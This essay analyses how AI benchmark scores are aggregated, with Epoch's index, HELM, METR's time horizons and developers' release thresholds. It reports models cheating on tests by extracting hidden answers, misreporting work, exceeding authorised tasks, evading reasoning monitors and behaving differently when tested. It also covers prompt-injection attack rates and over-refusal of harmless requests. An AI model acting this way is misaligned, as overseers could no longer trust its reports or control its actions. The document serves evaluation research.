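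Averages are hard to compare over time, because tests become too easy. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Once every leading model scores 100% on a test, the test can't rank them. But replacing a test in an index changes every model's average, so old averages can't be compared with new ones.

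The research organisation Epoch AI deals with this by estimating how hard each test is. Ho, Denain and colleagues describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each AI model a capability *C*, and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope α. It chooses these values so that the predicted scores,

1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))),

come as close as possible to the real ones. Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 0, a hard test has a difficulty of 4, and both have a slope of 1. An old model with a capability of 0 should score 50% on the easy test and 2% on the hard one. A new model with a capability of 4 should score 98% and 50%. Even if the old model never took the hard test and the new one never took the easy test, Epoch can compare them as long as other models took both. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet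 at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

This makes the index useful for following progress over several years, and an error in one test has little effect on the result. But the method assumes that a single capability explains all the scores. If two tests are equally hard, a model that scores 88% on mathematics and 12% on coding gets the same capability estimate as one that scores 50% on both.

More specialised scores can reverse a general ranking. noze lists these results for five models on two of Artificial Analysis's indices:

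| Model | Intelligence Index | Coding Agent Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 67.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 61.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 65.1 |

Claude Opus 5 comes second on the first index and last on the second. A buyer who sees both columns and cares only about these two criteria can discard three of the models, because Claude Fable 5.1 beats them on both. The choice is then between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5. But some of the gaps are very small, such as the 0.2 points between Fable 5.1 and Astra on coding, and might not appear again if the tests were repeated.

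### Publishing the results separately

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), by Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, introduced HELM, the best-known early attempt to publish a full profile of results. The team tested 30 language models on 16 core tasks and tried to measure seven things on each: accuracy, calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They were able to measure 98 of the 112 combinations of task and measure.

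The separate results showed relationships that an average would have hidden. More accurate models tended to be worse calibrated on a set of questions about everyday situations, but better calibrated on a set of science questions. A developer therefore couldn't assume that improving a model's accuracy would also make its confidence more trustworthy.

A more recent example is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the AI security company Gray Swan. This public record of safety tests had 78 model reports by late November 2026. Gray Swan writes the tests, runs new models on them and keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. Its 17 tests measure, among other things, how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks and how well a model's safeguards withstand attempts to get help with chemical weapons.

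Different developers lead on different tests. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places on reward hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Google's models took the first two places on prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind.

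A company whose agents write software unsupervised might therefore start with OpenAI's models, and one whose agents read emails from strangers might start with Google's. Anyone producing a single safety ranking would have to decide which of these problems matters more.

Fakti, a Bulgarian news site, reports that Gray Swan introduced 12 of the 17 tests with Nvidia, which also develops models. That is a reason for some caution, although one of Nvidia's own models did worst on prompt injection, where attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time.

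### Treating tests as voters

HELM also ranked models by mean win rate, the share of rival models that a model beats on a test, averaged over the tests. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares such rankings to elections, with models as candidates and tests as voters. Arrow's theorem then applies to any method that uses only the order of the models on each test.

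Suppose model J beats model K on two of three tests, and K beats J on the third. J has a mean win rate of 67% and K has 33%. Two weaker models then join the ranking. Both lose to J and K on the first two tests, but on the third they beat J and lose to K. J now beats all three rivals on two tests and none on the third, so its win rate stays at 67%. K beats two of its three rivals on each of the first two tests and all three on the third. Its win rate rises to 78%, which puts it ahead of J although neither model has changed.

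Average scores don't depend on which other models take part, but they do depend on how widely each test spreads the scores. Suppose model J scores 80 on coding and 50 on reasoning, while model K scores 60 and 65. J leads with an average of 65 to K's 62.5. If the testers replace half the coding questions with ones that no model can answer, J's coding score falls to 40 and K's to 30. J still wins on coding and K on reasoning, but K now has the higher average, 47.5 to 45.

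Zhang and Hardt measured how sensitive real benchmarks are to changes like these. They consider the changes irrelevant because the original models stay in the same order on each test. They studied seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the order of the models differed between a benchmark's tests, the more easily an irrelevant change altered the overall ranking.

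If model J beats model K on every test, neither adding other models nor changing the spread of the scores can put K ahead. But then any one of the tests would have been enough to rank them. Testers usually add varied tests to capture different abilities, which makes the overall ranking depend more on arbitrary choices. Epoch's method can correct for some differences in difficulty, but it can't determine how much coding should count relative to reasoning.

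### One measurement with three results

Even a score for one kind of ability can depend on how testers account for a second criterion. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. METR reports a 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can keep running.

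Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another it hid code in its early submissions that revealed the tests its final program would have to pass. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
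|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond METR's reliable range |

The rules give such different results because they count cheating differently. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and gets the answer by cheating in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers discard those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

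METR normally counts cheating as failure, so, as with Li and colleagues' gate, a model gets no credit for completing a task unless its method was honest. The resulting figure is useful to an employer who wants to know what work the model can do within the rules. But it may understate the danger from a model that could have solved some of the tasks honestly and cheated because it was easier.

If METR had prevented the cheating, each of those attempts would have either succeeded or failed, so the first and last estimates give rough limits on what Sol could have achieved honestly. The middle estimate assumes that Sol would have done about as well on the discarded attempts as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheated mainly when it was stuck. Discarding the attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

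Sol's rank depends on the scoring rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that a result of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A result of more than 270 hours would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6. A table listing only one figure would hide the choice of rule, which matters more than most differences between the models.

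METR considers none of the three figures robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other test scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and couldn't fully automate AI research. It also warned that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a separate cheating rate would need interpretation too.

### Minimum standards for release

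A developer deciding whether to release a model has to combine the results itself rather than leave that to readers. Many developers use thresholds, which are mainly of two kinds. A capability threshold marks a level of ability that calls for extra precautions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes assessments that check for capabilities specified in advance and inform what the developer does next. A behavioural standard is a minimum the model must meet, such as staying within the task it was given.

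OpenAI applied a behavioural standard in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users about its work.

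NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was less likely to give up when a task became hard, but that this improvement didn't make up for the failures. Under a weighted sum, a large enough improvement could have outweighed them.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI then briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it after cutting off their internet access. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

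Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the new model's system card, OpenAI's report on its safety tests. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Honest reporting was one of the two standards that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.1 Astra, so GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been better than GPT-6.1 Astra. But Jain's statement gave no figure for the standard, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same one.

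The system card also shows that reaching a capability threshold doesn't necessarily prevent a model's release. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement, and it reaches the higher "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI strengthened safeguards in response and then released the model.

GPT-6.2 Astra placed first on reward hacking in Gray Swan's tests, but other results in the card make that ranking harder to interpret. The model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. METR had warned in its report on Sol that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could mean that models had learned to avoid detection. On its own, a cheating rate of 0.8% is consistent with either a more honest model or one that behaves better when tested.

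Outsiders can check a threshold only if the developer states it clearly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the frameworks of five large developers sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most other companies.

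A developer that required extra safeguards for models above a certain time horizon would have to specify the scoring rule as well as the threshold. If the threshold were 40 hours, Sol would not need the safeguards under the rule that counts cheating as failure, but would need them under the other two rules.

A threshold also gives little protection if it depends on what competitors do. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that several of the 12 companies it studied measure risk relative to their competitors. This could weaken standards across the industry, because if each company accepts any risk that a rival already takes, one careless release raises the level of risk they all accept.

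### The drawbacks of separate results

A developer that publishes separate results can choose which ones to include. VentureBeat compared what three companies disclosed about prompt injection. Anthropic published success rates from 0% to 78.6% for different attack routes against Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI published only benchmark scores for GPT-5.2, and Google published only relative improvements for Gemini 3. Someone skimming these disclosures might conclude that Anthropic's model was the least safe because its worst figure was public, and a developer that expects this reaction has a reason to disclose less.

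Even companies that publish a lot of results may use tests so different that their percentages can't be ranked against each other. In a later comparison of four developers, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.8 with an outside benchmark, an automated attack tool and 129 browser environments of its own, while OpenAI had used an internal test of connections to other software.

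An independent tester avoids some of this by giving every model the same tests, but may not have the time or money to run them all. Gray Swan's page showed chemical misuse results for 54 models and reward-hacking results for only 20. It listed results for Gemini 4 Neon on eight of the 17 tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Larger tests also use more computing power, and testers who share limited access to a model often can't finish them in time.

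With this many criteria, readers can seldom rule out a model because another beats it on every test. If the rankings of 78 models on the 17 tests were independent, the chance that any model beat another on all of them would be less than 5%. Results on real tests are correlated, and the tracker found that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. Even so, most readers will have to weigh some results against others, often without noticing.

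The order in which results are presented can affect how readers weigh them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens with gains in professional work and lower costs, while the finding about omitted obstacles is in the system card. Someone who reads only the opening therefore won't take honest reporting into account.

Leaderboards can have the same effect. Scale AI's *Fortress* (2025) pairs each harmful request with a similar harmless one, then reports how much risk a model's answers pose and how often it refuses harmless requests. It ranks models by the risk score and puts the refusal score in brackets. A model that refused everything would come first, and only readers who checked the brackets would see that it was useless. This ranking gives safety strict priority over usefulness, even though Scale AI describes the ideal model as doing well on both.
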